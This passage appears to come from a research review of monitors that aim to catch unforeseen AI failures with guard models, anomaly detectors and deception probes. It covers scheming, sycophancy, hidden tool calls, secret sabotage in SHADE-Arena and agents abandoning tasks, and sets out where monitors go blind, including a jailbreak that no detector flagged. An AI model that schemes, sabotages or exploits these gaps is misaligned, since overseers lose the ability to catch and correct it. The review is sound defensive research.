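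For scheming, sycophancy and controlling advice, the prompts resemble those in training and only the replies are a new kind. For the other four failure types, the prompts are unfamiliar too. To get harmless but unfamiliar examples, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili.

Feng and colleagues checked for leakage by having a language model judge search samples of the training data for conversations that matched a description of each failure type. For six of the types, the judge matched at most 4.0% of training conversations. For controlling advice, it matched 7.8% of the guard model's training set. Feng and colleagues attribute most matches to mistakes by the judge. But the mistakes they print are all test conversations that the judge rejected, and some of those rejections look correct. For example, one conversation labeled "extremely sycophantic" is an ordinary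 reply to a request for a parmesan puffs recipe.

If the 7.8% figure were accurate, the training set would contain about 6,600 examples of controlling advice. That could help explain why the guard model detects this withheld type far better than any other.

Conversation length and reading difficulty overlap heavily between the training and test sets, so neither gives the failures away easily.

### Combining the scores

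Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a guard model on the labelled conversations. They fine-tuned a second model on the safe ones and used it to measure perplexity. They fitted the Mahalanobis detector to the guard model's activations on safe training conversations.

These scores have very different scales. Typical Mahalanobis distances run from 50 to 100, while the guard model's raw scores are much smaller. Feng and colleagues combined them with a weighted sum:

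S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ·S_anomaly(x).

They chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on familiar harms at a 1% false positive rate, so that adding the anomaly detector would not make the monitor worse at catching those harms. This choice used no withheld data. To use both anomaly scores, they normalised and averaged them before applying λ.

The stated idea was to flag a conversation if it looks either unsafe or unfamiliar, but adding the guard score to λ times the anomaly distance lets a low guard score offset a large distance. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the alarm threshold is 8. A conversation with a guard score of +1 triggers an alarm at a distance above 70, while one with a guard score of −3 needs a distance above 110, which is beyond the typical range. A guard model that is confidently wrong can therefore prevent an alarm on an unfamiliar conversation. This is a serious drawback for catching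 unforeseen failures, because a harm classifier may give confident scores to inputs unlike its training data.

Feng and colleagues also tried an ensemble of five guard models, taking the highest of their scores, but it did slightly worse than a single guard model. They hoped that at least one model would flag unfamiliar conversations that the others missed, but the models' scores were highly correlated, so they mostly missed the same conversations. Taking the maximum also raises the scores of some safe conversations, which pushes up the threshold.

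### Recall on the withheld types

The next table gives recall at a 1% false positive rate on familiar safe conversations for monitors based on Gemma 2 9B, an open 9-billion-parameter model from Google. The prompted judge, a version of the same model trained only to follow instructions, scored each conversation from 0 to 100.

| Failure type | Guard model | Guard + perplexity | Guard + Mahalanobis | Guard + both | Prompted judge |
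|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harms | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% | 50.1% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% | 13.8% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% | 20.2% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% | 33.2% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% | 10.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% | 14.7% |
| Missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
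| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| Average, all eight rows | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% | 18.2% |
| Average, seven withheld types | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% | 13.6% |

Feng and colleagues report the average over all eight rows, including familiar harms. On the withheld types alone, the guard model's recall averages 31.3%, about a third of its recall on familiar harms. Adding Mahalanobis distance raises recall on the withheld types by 6.8 percentage points, and adding both anomaly scores raises it by 7.9.

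Most of the improvement comes from jailbreaks and scheming. Many of the jailbreaks contain ciphers or other strange text, and the scheming conversations contain long passages of reasoning, so both look unusual on the surface. The two tool-call types are the closest to agent failures, and every method Feng and colleagues tested caught less than 15% of each. Adding both anomaly scores improves the three rows for tool calls and code by a total of 0.1 points.

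Perplexity fails on tool calls because averaging over all tokens dilutes the few surprising ones. In one example, a user asks for a pizza and the assistant calls a function that calculates mortgage payments. Sycophantic replies are easier to detect because flattering words appear throughout. Adding perplexity to the combination of the guard and Mahalanobis distance reduced recall on hidden tool calls from 8.5% to 2.2%.

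To understand the Mahalanobis scores, Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of a larger guard model, based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B. Familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. Tool-call deception and insecure code lay furthest from the line, and they say these types benefited most from the anomaly detector, though that is true only in relative terms. Recall on insecure code rose from 0% to 3.2%, while recall on jailbreaks rose from 32.0% to 54.2%.

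MOOD does not show how well anomaly detection works without a harm classifier, because Feng and colleagues report no results for perplexity or Mahalanobis distance alone. The only anomaly score they tested alone came from prompting the model to estimate its certainty about a conversation's safety. This score had an average recall of 7.1% across the failure types withheld from training.

The prompted judge's results are also hard to interpret. With five of the six underlying models, it caught nothing, not even familiar harms. The judge sometimes gave safe conversations very bad scores. If it gave the worst possible score to more than 1% of them, no threshold could keep false alarms within the 1% target and still flag anything. This problem comes from combining coarse scores with a strict threshold, so the results are weak evidence of whether the judge could recognise the failures.

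### How much depends on the settings

Feng and colleagues compared six ways of extracting activations for the Mahalanobis detector. They took activations from either the original pre-trained model or the fine-tuned guard model, and used the last token, the average over tokens or the maximum over tokens. The guard model's last token gave the 38.1% in the table. The other five methods gave between 31.9% and 33.4%, barely above the guard model alone.

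It makes sense to prefer the last token because the guard model learned to classify conversations from it. But the published comparison uses the withheld failure types, so an operator could not have run it in advance. An operator who had picked one of the other five settings would have gained at most about 2 points.

The threshold matters just as much. The next table comes from a separate set of results for Gemma 2 9B, which differ slightly from the main results at 1%. Its averages include familiar harms.

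| False positive rate | Guard model | Guard + perplexity | Guard + Mahalanobis | Guard + both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 33.7% | 36.0% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| 1% | 38.8% | 43.1% | 43.1% | 44.8% |
| 2% | 44.1% | 48.2% | 56.3% | 50.2% |

Mahalanobis distance adds only 1.2 points at a 0.5% false-alarm rate but 12.2 at 2%, so many withheld failures evidently score just below the stricter thresholds. The thresholds are uncertain because they are based on few false alarms, about 22 of 2,160 conversations at the 1% rate and about 11 at 0.5%. The true rate behind the 1% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 1.4%.

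Feng and colleagues also argue that adding anomaly detection is more effective than using a bigger guard model. With both anomaly scores added, a monitor based on Qwen2.5 1.5B averaged 36.7%, compared with 36.0% for a guard model based on Qwen2.5 32B, which is about 20 times larger. The small monitor also scored higher on the withheld types alone, at 29.9% compared with 28.5%. But the large guard model caught more of the familiar harms, at 88.6% compared with 84.2%. The combination also runs two small models, one of them for perplexity, so it uses closer to a tenth of the large model's computation than a twentieth.

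The result does not hold for Gemma. The best combination based on the 2-billion-parameter model averaged 34.8%, below the 40.4% of the 27-billion-parameter guard model. The combination of all three scores also did worse at 27 billion parameters than at 9 billion. Feng and colleagues suspect that the largest model needed different training settings.

### Would more varied labels work better?

Production guard models are trained on many more kinds of harm than MOOD's training set contains. To test whether greater variety solves the problem, Feng and colleagues trained each "all-but-one" guard model on the original data plus six of the seven withheld types, then tested it on the seventh. The next table compares average recall over the seven types at a 1% false positive rate. For each underlying model, the middle column shows the combination that did best on the withheld types, which biases the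 comparison in favour of the combinations.

| Underlying model | Guard model alone | Best combination with an anomaly score | All-but-one guard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 21.4% | 27.4% | 36.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31.3% | 39.2% | 51.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 32.9% | 35.9% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 21.5% | 29.9% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.0% | 31.7% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 28.5% | 37.1% | 41.9% |

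More varied labels helped more than anomaly detection did with every model. On Gemma 2 9B, they raised recall to 40.7% on hidden tool calls, 30.7% on missing or failed tools and 81.6% on scheming. The combination with both anomaly scores was still better on jailbreaks and slightly better on sycophancy and controlling advice. Recall on insecure code remained very low, at 1.9%.

Feng and colleagues conclude more cautiously that developers should not rely on variety alone. Some of the withheld types are similar to each other, so the training data for an all-but-one model may include a type much like the one it is tested on. For example, training on hidden tool calls alone raised recall on missing or failed tools to 28.4%, nearly the full 30.7%.

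To separate the effects of variety and similarity, the researchers trained guard models with one extra failure type each and counted a failure as caught if any of the six relevant models flagged it. This "union" had an average recall of 47.0% on Gemma 2 9B. The all-but-one models had higher average recall. They did much better on hidden tool calls and scheming, but about the same or worse on most other types. The comparison favours the union because its limit on false alarms was looser. Each of its six models could wrongly flag 1% of safe conversations, so together they could flag up to 6%.

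The all-but-one results could be too optimistic because the added conversations are all harmful, so a guard model might learn to treat any tool call as a sign of harm. MOOD has no test set of harmless conversations with tool calls to check for this. However, training on jailbreaks alone raised recall on hidden tool calls from 2.8% to 20.8%, which a simple association with tool calls cannot explain.

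Evidence from deception probes is mixed. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish true from false statements of five types, including facts, logic and ethics. The probes transferred well between these types but were close to chance (AUROC of about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, where the model had changed its answer to match a user's stated belief.

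A probe trained on all types together, including sycophantic lies, did well on all of them. The model's activations therefore contain a signal common to every type, but the probes did not learn it without examples of sycophantic lies. Ying and colleagues could predict almost perfectly how well a probe would transfer to a new type by comparing its weights with those of a probe trained on that type. An operator can't make this comparison for unforeseen failures, because training the second probe requires examples of them.

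Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) also found, in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, that detection improved more when the type of deception was known. A single probe for all types improved AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type after the fact improved it by 0.108.

The most encouraging result comes from *Telling FIBS* (2026), in which Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues trained probes on a much larger dataset of 163,016 transcripts from 28 families. Half of the transcripts contain a statement that the model has reason to know is false. The researchers tested the probes on SHADE-Arena, a set of environments in which an agent does an ordinary task while secretly pursuing a harmful one. The probes' AUROC was 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions.

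This success relies on turning sabotage detection into lie detection. After each step, Hollinsworth and colleagues added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They compared the probe's score when the agent's answer was "No" with its score when the answer was "Yes". If the agent has sabotaged the task, "No" is a lie, which the probe was trained to detect.

The method could cover many failures that nobody has listed, if the agent represents its own behaviour as something the user did not want. It would probably miss an honest misunderstanding, as when the document-editing agent in Kumar and colleagues' study followed a wrong assumption about style. In BashArena, another set of agent tasks, the general question caused false alarms on long runs. Hollinsworth and colleagues instead asked about "a hidden side task", but writing that question requires some knowledge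 of the failure.

Detection also improved with more training data. But each smaller training set still contained all 28 families, so this result shows the effect of the amount of data, not its variety.

### The cost in false alarms

The 1% limit on false alarms does not cover the harmless Swahili conversations, on which the monitors based on Gemma 2 9B had these false positive rates:

| Monitor | Harmless Swahili flagged |
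|---|---|
| Guard model | 0.0% |
| Guard + prompted uncertainty score | 1.1% |
| Guard + perplexity | 10.9% |
| Guard + Mahalanobis | 98.4% |
| Guard + both | 97.8% |
| Guard + Mahalanobis, with 20 Swahili conversations in the reference set | 7.6% |

Whether the added recall is worth this cost depends on how much harmless traffic is new. If a share q of it is as unfamiliar as Swahili, the overall false positive rate with Mahalanobis distance is

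(1 − q) × 1% + q × 98.4%.

When 1% of harmless conversations are of a new kind (q = 1%), the Mahalanobis combination's false positive rate is about 2%. If an operator accepts that rate, lowering the guard model's threshold raises the guard model's average recall from 38.8% to 44.1%. The combination averages 43.1% or 44.8%, depending on which results are used, so its advantage disappears even at this low q. When q is 5%, the combination's false positive rate is almost 6%.

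Perplexity looks like the better choice on these figures. It provides most of the improvement in recall, and when q is 1%, the overall false positive rate is only about 1.1%. But this conclusion is based on only one kind of benign novelty, and another kind might affect perplexity more.

Feng and colleagues respond that developers can easily remove such false alarms by adding harmless examples to the reference set. In their test, adding the 20 Swahili conversations did not reduce recall on the withheld types. It may seem surprising that 20 examples can matter among tens of thousands, but the Mahalanobis formula explains it. Suppose Swahili shifts the activations in one direction and adds d² to the squared distance. If a share ε of the new reference set is in Swahili, refitting reduces this addition to roughly

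d² / (1 + εd²).

Suppose d² is 6,000, which is plausible because typical distances of 50 to 100 have squares of 2,500 to 10,000. If 20 examples are in a reference set of 40,000 conversations, ε is 0.0005 and the addition falls from 6,000 to 1,500.

The correction works so well because all Swahili conversations differ from the rest in the same obvious way. They are translations of familiar conversations, so nothing else about them is new. The harmless changes an agent encounters may be much more varied, such as a new tool, a customer's unusual file format or a task that nobody has requested before. If each of these shifts the activations in its own direction, the correction needs examples of each, which people have to find by reviewing false alarms. Twenty reviews are worthwhile for a new language that will account for thousands of conversations, but hardly for a task that occurs 30 times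 a year. Even after the correction, harmless Swahili conversations trigger alarms more than seven times as often as familiar ones.

Adding harmless examples can also hide harmful ones. After the refit, any conversation that shifts the activations in the same direction as the added examples gets a lower score, even if it is harmful. The formula also describes how a detector comes to accept undetected failures in its reference set. The unchanged recall on MOOD does not rule this out, because the withheld failures are in English.

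Feng and colleagues did not test harmful conversations in Swahili, so the guard model's perfect record on harmless ones is also ambiguous. The model might be able to distinguish harmless conversations from harmful ones, or it might never flag anything in Swahili.

Harm classifiers can also raise more false alarms on unfamiliar harmless inputs. When Fomin withheld a category of harmless prompts from training, the probes' false positive rate on those prompts rose from 5.8% to 9.5%. A fuller version of MOOD would include several kinds of harmless novelty, such as tool errors that the assistant reports honestly, and pair each with a harmful counterpart. In the tool error example, experimenters could then measure whether a monitor responds to deception or just to the error message.

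## Why studies of safe-only detectors disagree

Two studies fitted anomaly detectors to safe data only and reached seemingly opposite conclusions about whether these outperform classifiers trained on labelled harms. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) reports that its detector beats leading guard models on most benchmarks. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) found that a probe trained on labelled harms beat every safe-only detector on all six language models tested. Most of the conflict comes from the choice of safe and harmful examples.

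### Comparing a prompt with its nearest neighbours

Ganguly and colleagues collected about 40,000 safe prompts from public datasets of instructions to AI assistants, such as Alpaca and Dolly. Their detector uses three text encoders, each of which turns a prompt into an embedding. For each encoder, the detector draws balls around the embeddings and computes four features of a new prompt.

| Ball | Yes-or-no feature | Numerical feature |
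|---|---|---|
| Around each reference prompt, reaching its k-th nearest reference prompt | Is the new prompt inside any of these balls? | Number of these balls that contain the new prompt, rescaled |
| Around the new prompt, reaching its k-th nearest neighbour in the test batch | Does the ball contain any reference prompt? | Share of reference prompts inside the ball |

This gives 12 numbers per prompt. A one-class support vector machine learns a boundary around the numbers for safe prompts and flags prompts that fall outside it. Another version uses a Gaussian mixture.

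The features in the second row depend on the rest of the test batch. Suppose k is 5, the batch contains 1,000 prompts and the reference set contains 20,000. If the whole batch is safe, the ball around a new prompt contains on average 100 reference prompts (5/1,000 of 20,000). If the batch contains hundreds of offensive tweets, the five nearest neighbours of each tweet are probably other tweets. The ball around each tweet is then small and may contain no reference prompts, which strongly suggests an anomaly.

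This signal disappears when harmful prompts are rare. If only one prompt in the batch is harmful, all its neighbours in the batch are safe. Because safe prompts come from the same distribution as the reference set, a ball large enough to reach five of them again contains 100 reference prompts on average. The two batch features therefore cannot distinguish an isolated harmful prompt from a safe one. The offline detectors for quirky models had the same weakness.

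### What the 2.0% counts

The most striking result comes from OffensEval, a collection of tweets. Ganguly and colleagues report that when each detector is set to catch 95% of harmful prompts, theirs flags 2.0% of safe ones and the guard model DuoGuard flags 75.2%.

Their numbers fit a different definition, in which the rate is a share of the harmful prompts. One of their smaller tests had 250 safe prompts and 46 harmful ones, and its rate of 4.35% matches 2 of 46 but no whole number out of 250. Another had 1,500 safe prompts and 600 harmful ones, and its rate of 22.17% matches 133 of 600 but no whole number out of 1,500. The calculation evidently treated safe prompts as the positive class, a convention that Yang and colleagues describe in their survey. If so, the 2.0% is the share of offensive tweets that the detector misses when it flags 5% of safe prompts, which means a recall of 98.0%.

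The next table uses this reading to compare the support vector machine version with whichever guard model or commercial moderation service missed the fewest harmful texts.

| Benchmark | Harmful texts | Missed by safe-only detector | Missed by best other system |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | Offensive tweets | 2.0% | 51.7% |
| HatEval | Hateful tweets | 4.1% | 25.9% |
| Civil Comments | Toxic comments on news sites | 17.2% | 14.1% |
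| AdvBench | Harmful instructions | 17.3% | 66.5% |
| HarmBench | Harmful instructions | 58.5% | 36.0% |
| BeaverTails | Harmful questions | 87.6% | 72.7% |
| XSTest | Short harmful questions | 87.6% | 73.8% |

Several guard models have a rate of 100% in the published results, partly because of how they were scored. They output only a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe", which the researchers converted to a few fixed scores. Coarse scores probably caused the same problem for the prompted judge in MOOD.

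The low miss rates also depend heavily on the batch features. On four benchmarks, the full detector missed 0.1% to 1.6% of harmful prompts. Without the batch features, it missed 20.8% to 34.9%, which is a more realistic estimate for an operator who rarely receives harmful prompts. Switching to larger encoders, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, also raised the share of missed tweets on OffensEval from 2.0% to about 40%.

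### Recognising harm or recognising the source

In most of these tests, the safe prompts came from the same instruction datasets as the reference set, so a detector could catch an offensive tweet just because it is a tweet. BeaverTails and XSTest contain harmful questions that look much more like ordinary requests to an assistant, so the detector can rely less on differences in source. Its AUROC was only 0.608 on BeaverTails and 0.580 on XSTest.

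OffensEval includes harmless tweets, so Ganguly and colleagues could have checked this directly by measuring how many of them the detector flags, but they report no such figure. WildGuardMix contains both harmful and harmless prompts, but they again took the safe examples from instruction datasets. They also counted every adversarially phrased prompt as harmful, even those labeled harmless, so a detector scores higher if it flags odd phrasing.

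The results on other languages and specialist subjects have the same problem. On a benchmark of toxic prompts in 14 languages, a detector that the researchers describe as fitted only to English had an AUROC of about 0.98 in every language. But they give no false positive rates for harmless prompts in those languages, and Feng and colleagues' Swahili test shows how high these rates can be. The detector's AUROC was also above 0.995 for harmful prompts about code and human resources, but this does not show that it would accept ordinary questions about either subject.

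Detection can be very easy when the safe data and the anomalies cover different topics. In another of their experiments, the safe data were mathematics problems and the anomalies were texts about cooking, literature or philosophy. Nearly every method performed almost perfectly, though a text about cooking is not harmful.

Two experiments did use safe and harmful texts from the same source. OR-Bench contains safe prompts that sound dangerous as well as toxic ones. When fitted to 3,500 of the safe prompts, the support vector machine version of the detector missed 25.2% of the toxic prompts and the Gaussian mixture version missed 22.2%. The guard model Llama Guard 3 missed 14.8%, although its AUROC was lower, at 0.891 compared with 0.934 and 0.911. The detector evidently does more than recognise which source a text came from, but it loses its large advantage when the sources match, even with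 reference examples from the same benchmark.

The other experiment used HH-RLHF, in which people chose the better of two replies to the same prompt. Ganguly and colleagues fitted their detector to the chosen replies and tested whether it could pick out the rejected ones. AUROC was about 0.5 for every method. They attribute this to profanity in the chosen replies and to the two replies in each pair being so similar. This test is probably too harsh, because a rejected reply is only the less preferred of the two and may be harmless.

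The detector did much better on 46 harmful requests rewritten as a student's questions, with an AUROC of 0.98. The researchers suspect this is because the requests express harmful intent in unusual ways. But the safe prompts came from Dolly, so the detector could also have distinguished the rewritten requests by their style.

### Sparse features, clusters and masks

Chen and colleagues, a team at ETH Zürich, monitored activations instead of text embeddings. They used six open language models with 1.5 to 26 billion parameters and recorded each model's activations at the last token of its own reply. A sparse autoencoder then converted the activations a into 16,384 features:

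z = ReLU(Wa + b),

where W and b are learned and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training rewards the autoencoder for restoring a from z and penalises the total size of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. In the four models for which the researchers give figures, an average reply activated between 48 and 227 features.

Because safe replies vary so much, the main method groups the safe examples into 50 to 200 clusters and calculates an average for each. It also applies a mask, which keeps the 25 to 400 features that are most often active on safe data and ignores the rest. If M is the set of features in the mask and μ_c is the average of the cluster nearest to a new reply x, the anomaly score is

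s(x) = Σ_{j∈M} |z_j(x) − μ_{c,j}|.

Without the mask, thousands of small random differences can hide one important difference. The mask raised AUROC by 0.119 on GPT-oss 20B and by 0.090 on Gemma 4 26B, but changed it by at most 0.014 on the other models.

A second method learns a separate mask for each cluster and uses the autoencoder's reconstruction error as the score. Averaged over the five larger models, its AUROC was 0.909 and the main method's was 0.904. A Gaussian mixture on the raw activations reached 0.903 and a plain Mahalanobis distance reached 0.893, so clusters and masks added little on average.

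Within a cluster, safe and unsafe replies mostly activated the same features. On every model, the median overlap between the two sets of commonly active features was at least 94%. Unsafe replies differed from safe ones in how strongly they activated those features. This makes it risky to assume that a new harm will activate features that never appear in safe data.

Chen and colleagues' reference set controls for source better than the one in Ganguly and colleagues' main tests. Chen and colleagues tested for harmful content from BeaverTails, hateful language from ToxiGen and attacks from HarmBench. Their safe data included harmless examples from the first two benchmarks and the models' refusals of HarmBench attacks, so a detector that flags everything from these benchmarks would raise many false alarms. This control is only partial because the safe data also contain mathematics, code and exam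 questions, which are easy to tell apart from hateful or dangerous conversations. On HarmBench, a detector might also succeed by recognising refusals.

The two studies got different results even with the same method. In Ganguly and colleagues' tests, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.252 on BeaverTails, so harmful questions usually looked more typical than the safe prompts. In Chen and colleagues' study, its average AUROC over the three benchmarks was between 0.756 and 0.914, depending on the model. Besides the different reference sets, a likely reason is that activations at the end of a reply, unlike a text embedding of the prompt, reflect how the model responded.

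### The labelled probe is a ceiling

The next table compares a linear probe trained on labelled data with the best safe-only detector for each model and measure. Recall is measured at a 5% false positive rate, and all figures are averages over the three benchmarks.

| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, best safe-only | Recall, probe | Recall, best safe-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.993 | 0.914 | 96.4% | 69.4% |
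| Llama 3 8B | 0.972 | 0.937 | 90.5% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.993 | 0.942 | 95.7% | 63.9% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.990 | 0.925 | 94.8% | 72.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.983 | 0.904 | 94.2% | 64.2% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.982 | 0.794 | 87.6% | 35.9% |

AUROC understates the gap an operator would see. On Llama 3, the AUROC difference is only 0.035, but at a 5% false positive rate the probe catches about twice as many harmful cases.

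The probe learned from labelled unsafe examples, apparently from the same three benchmarks, since the researchers describe no other unsafe data. They call the probe a "reference ceiling" and report no test that withheld a category of harm from its training. The gap therefore shows how much labels help with known harms, but not whether the probe would still be better on an unforeseen harm. The guard models in MOOD lost about two-thirds of their recall on unforeseen harms.

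The safe-only results are probably also somewhat too high. Chen and colleagues chose the number of clusters and the mask size by AUROC, which requires labelled unsafe data. On Ministral, the main method's AUROC was 0.914 with 50 clusters but about 0.77 with 25 or 100. On Qwen3, it was 0.915 with a mask of 200 features and 0.378 with a mask of 50. An operator with only safe data would have no reliable way to avoid the bad settings.

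Chen and colleagues also tested their main method on an attack that adjusts the wording of a prompt until the model stops refusing. The attack succeeded on 49 of 50 harmful requests to Llama 3, and the detector flagged none of them, even though the attacker had not tried to evade it. This is strong evidence against the assumption that a successful attack must look unusual. Chen and colleagues do not claim that their detectors withstand attacks of this type.

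The two studies' test setups favoured different approaches. Ganguly and colleagues compared their detector with ready-made guard models, some of them designed to catch dangerous requests rather than insults on social media. Their detector also had the advantage of a reference set from the same datasets as the safe test prompts. In Chen and colleagues' study, the probe had the advantage because it had labelled examples of the harms in the test. Neither study compares the two approaches on a kind of harm absent from the classifier's training data, with safe and harmful examples from matching sources.

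### New harmless domains

Chen and colleagues also tested the effect of harmless but unfamiliar data by adding 10,042 examples from HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model chooses how a passage continues, and 43,835 ordinary requests for help from HH-RLHF. The main method's AUROC then ranged from 0.265 to 0.750 across the six models. On three of them it was below 0.5, which means the method usually rated an unsafe case as more normal than a harmless one.

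With a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe data, the method flagged 12% to 92% of the new harmless examples. On the same unsafe data, recall at this threshold was 0% to 29.5%, well below the earlier results. The new harmless examples cannot explain the lower recall, because the threshold was set on familiar data. One other difference is that this test pools all unsafe cases instead of averaging over the three benchmarks. The fall in AUROC may therefore overstate the effect of the new domains, but the false positive rates measure it directly.

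### Calibration with a few labels

The researchers then corrected the scores with a small labelled sample. For a case x in cluster c, the corrected score is

g(x) = a_c s(x) + b_c,

where a_c and b_c come from a logistic regression on the labelled cases in that cluster. A cluster with few labels borrows most of its correction from a regression on all the labelled cases together. The correction has to differ between clusters, because a single correction for all scores would leave the ranking unchanged.

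With labels for 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data, the main method's AUROC rose to between 0.962 and 0.986, and the second method's rose to between 0.976 and 0.990. The main method now flagged at most 4.1% of the new harmless examples, and it had a higher AUROC than the supervised probe on four of the six models.

This works because the unsafe cases and the new harmless cases concentrate in different clusters. On each model, half of the unsafe cases fell in two to nine clusters, and half of the new harmless ones fell in one to three other clusters. Much of the improvement can therefore come from learning which clusters should get higher or lower scores.

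The 1% sample included over 3,000 labelled harms from the study's roughly 314,000 unsafe cases, along with about 540 labelled examples from the new domains. The calibration also used half of the safe data held back from fitting, or roughly 20,000 cases. Calibrating with only about ten labelled examples each of unsafe and new harmless data still raised the main method's AUROC on every model, to between 0.730 and 0.892.

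A few labels can therefore help a safe-only detector a great deal, but calibrating on them makes it partly a harm classifier. The test cases also come from the same benchmarks as the labels, so the result is little evidence of how well the detector would catch harms missing from the labelled sample.

Calibration could even hide such harms. Suppose the alarm threshold is 18 and harmless story completions fall in one cluster with scores of about 30. Calibration might subtract 20 from every score in that cluster to stop the false alarms. If a new kind of harmful reply then falls in the same cluster with a score of 32, its corrected score is 12, so the detector misses a reply it would have flagged before calibration.

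An operator can label new harmless behaviour while reviewing false alarms, but starts with no unforeseen failures to label. Chen and colleagues do not report calibrating with harmless labels alone, which would have better matched this situation. The closest evidence is Feng and colleagues' correction for Swahili.

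## Comparisons on agent runs

Most of the tests described so far used single messages or short conversations. An agent run can contain dozens of steps with the harm in only one of them, so a score averaged over the whole run can hide it. An agent can also fail by leaving something out, in which case no step is harmful. Normal runs also differ between tasks, so forty steps may be routine for one task and a sign of trouble in another.

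SILENT-Bench, a dataset of customer-service runs by Naagarajan and Streif, shows how common omissions can be. They replayed 596 failed runs to find the step, if any, after which the agent could no longer reach its goal. Only 66 runs (11.1%) had such a step; the share was 36.4% in airline service and 2.3% in retail. In the other 530 runs, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a human while the task was still possible.

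### Activations, step counts and a prompted judge

In SILENT-Bench, an agent based on Llama 3.1 8B serves airline and retail customers simulated by another language model. A run succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state, regardless of what the agent tells the customer. The agent succeeded in only 64 of 660 runs, and those 64 form the reference set.

Just before each action, Naagarajan and Streif recorded the activations in the model's last layer, a list h of 4,096 numbers. The anomaly score of step t is

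zₜ = ‖(hₜ − μ)/σ‖ / √4096,

where μ and σ are the averages and standard deviations over the steps of successful runs. The score of a run is its highest zₜ. This is a Mahalanobis distance without the correlations between measurements, which 64 runs are far too few to estimate. Before scoring a successful run, they removed it from the reference set.

The table gives AUROC for this distance and for several alternatives.

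| Signal | All runs | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of activations | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Repeated tool calls and text | 0.670 | – | – |
| Transcript length | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Unusual sequences of tools | 0.619 | – | – |
| Distance of text embeddings | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| Prompted judge | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |

The judge, Mistral Small 24B, classified 99% of the runs as failures from their full transcripts. Because these labels could not rank the runs, Naagarajan and Streif scored each run by the probability the model assigned to "failure", but the AUROC was still no better than chance. The transcript does not show what the database should contain. Some tasks require no change to the database, so a successful run can end with the same polite hand-off as an abandoned one. Judges do much better when the harm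 is visible in the run, as GPT-5.2 did on the *AgentDoG* test set.

Detectors that look for loops had few to find, because an agent that gives up early does not repeat itself. Only 27.2% of failed runs contained a repeated tool call or transition between tools, compared with 14.1% of successful ones.

The result for text embeddings depends on which model plays the customer. In two smaller sets of runs, where the agent always chose its most likely next word, the AUROC for text embeddings fell from 0.805 with GPT-4o as the customer to 0.547 with an open model. The AUROC for activations rose slightly, from 0.781 to 0.810. A test with simulated users can therefore make a text monitor look much better or worse than it would be with real users.

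Many failed runs contain a visible clue, such as an error message from a tool. Naagarajan and Streif also compared 73 failures without any tool error with 62 successes. AUROC was 0.624 for activations (95% confidence interval 0.523 to 0.720) and 0.582 for text embeddings, whose interval included chance. This low performance is the most relevant result for an operator who already checks for tool errors.

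Even the main result may be somewhat optimistic. The 660 runs are four attempts at each of 165 tasks, so removing one successful run from the reference set can leave other successes on the same task. A success on a task that the reference set does not cover would probably look less normal. The retail figure is also uncertain because it is based on only 18 successes. In an earlier set with five retail successes, the same method had an AUROC of 0.473.

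### Run length as a baseline

Counting steps takes almost no compute and requires no access to the model. On airline runs, step count detected failures almost as well as the activations did (AUROC 0.769 versus 0.783), because agents that failed worked for longer before giving up. Failed retail runs were slightly shorter than successful ones, so length was useless for detecting them.

A detector that uses the highest step score can unintentionally measure run length. If each normal step has a 2% chance of exceeding a threshold, a 5-step run exceeds it 9.6% of the time and a 20-step run 33% of the time. Naagarajan and Streif estimated this effect by using regression to remove the part of each score that was predictable from run length. AUROC for activations fell from 0.787 to 0.679. The adjustment may also remove some real signal, but the remaining AUROC is clearly above chance.

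The tests also covered mathematical and financial questions, where a failure is a confident wrong answer. Across seven sets of runs, activations detected failures better than transcript length on four, equally well on one and worse on two. On the largest set, with 1,319 runs, AUROC was 0.73 for activations and 0.58 for length. On the smallest, with 100 runs, it was 0.65 for activations and 0.76 for length.

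Any detector for agent runs should therefore outperform two baselines, transcript length and step count, on each kind of task separately. Without these baselines, a high AUROC could mean only that failed runs in the test data were longer.

A similar shortcut exists for monitors meant to identify the step where a run went wrong. On one set of retail failures, always picking the last step was right 96% of the time, while picking the step with the most unusual activations was right 12% of the time. Picking the last step does so well because, when a failure has no decisive step, Naagarajan and Streif label the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always the end. On failures with a verified decisive step, its accuracy is close to chance.

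### Did labels help?

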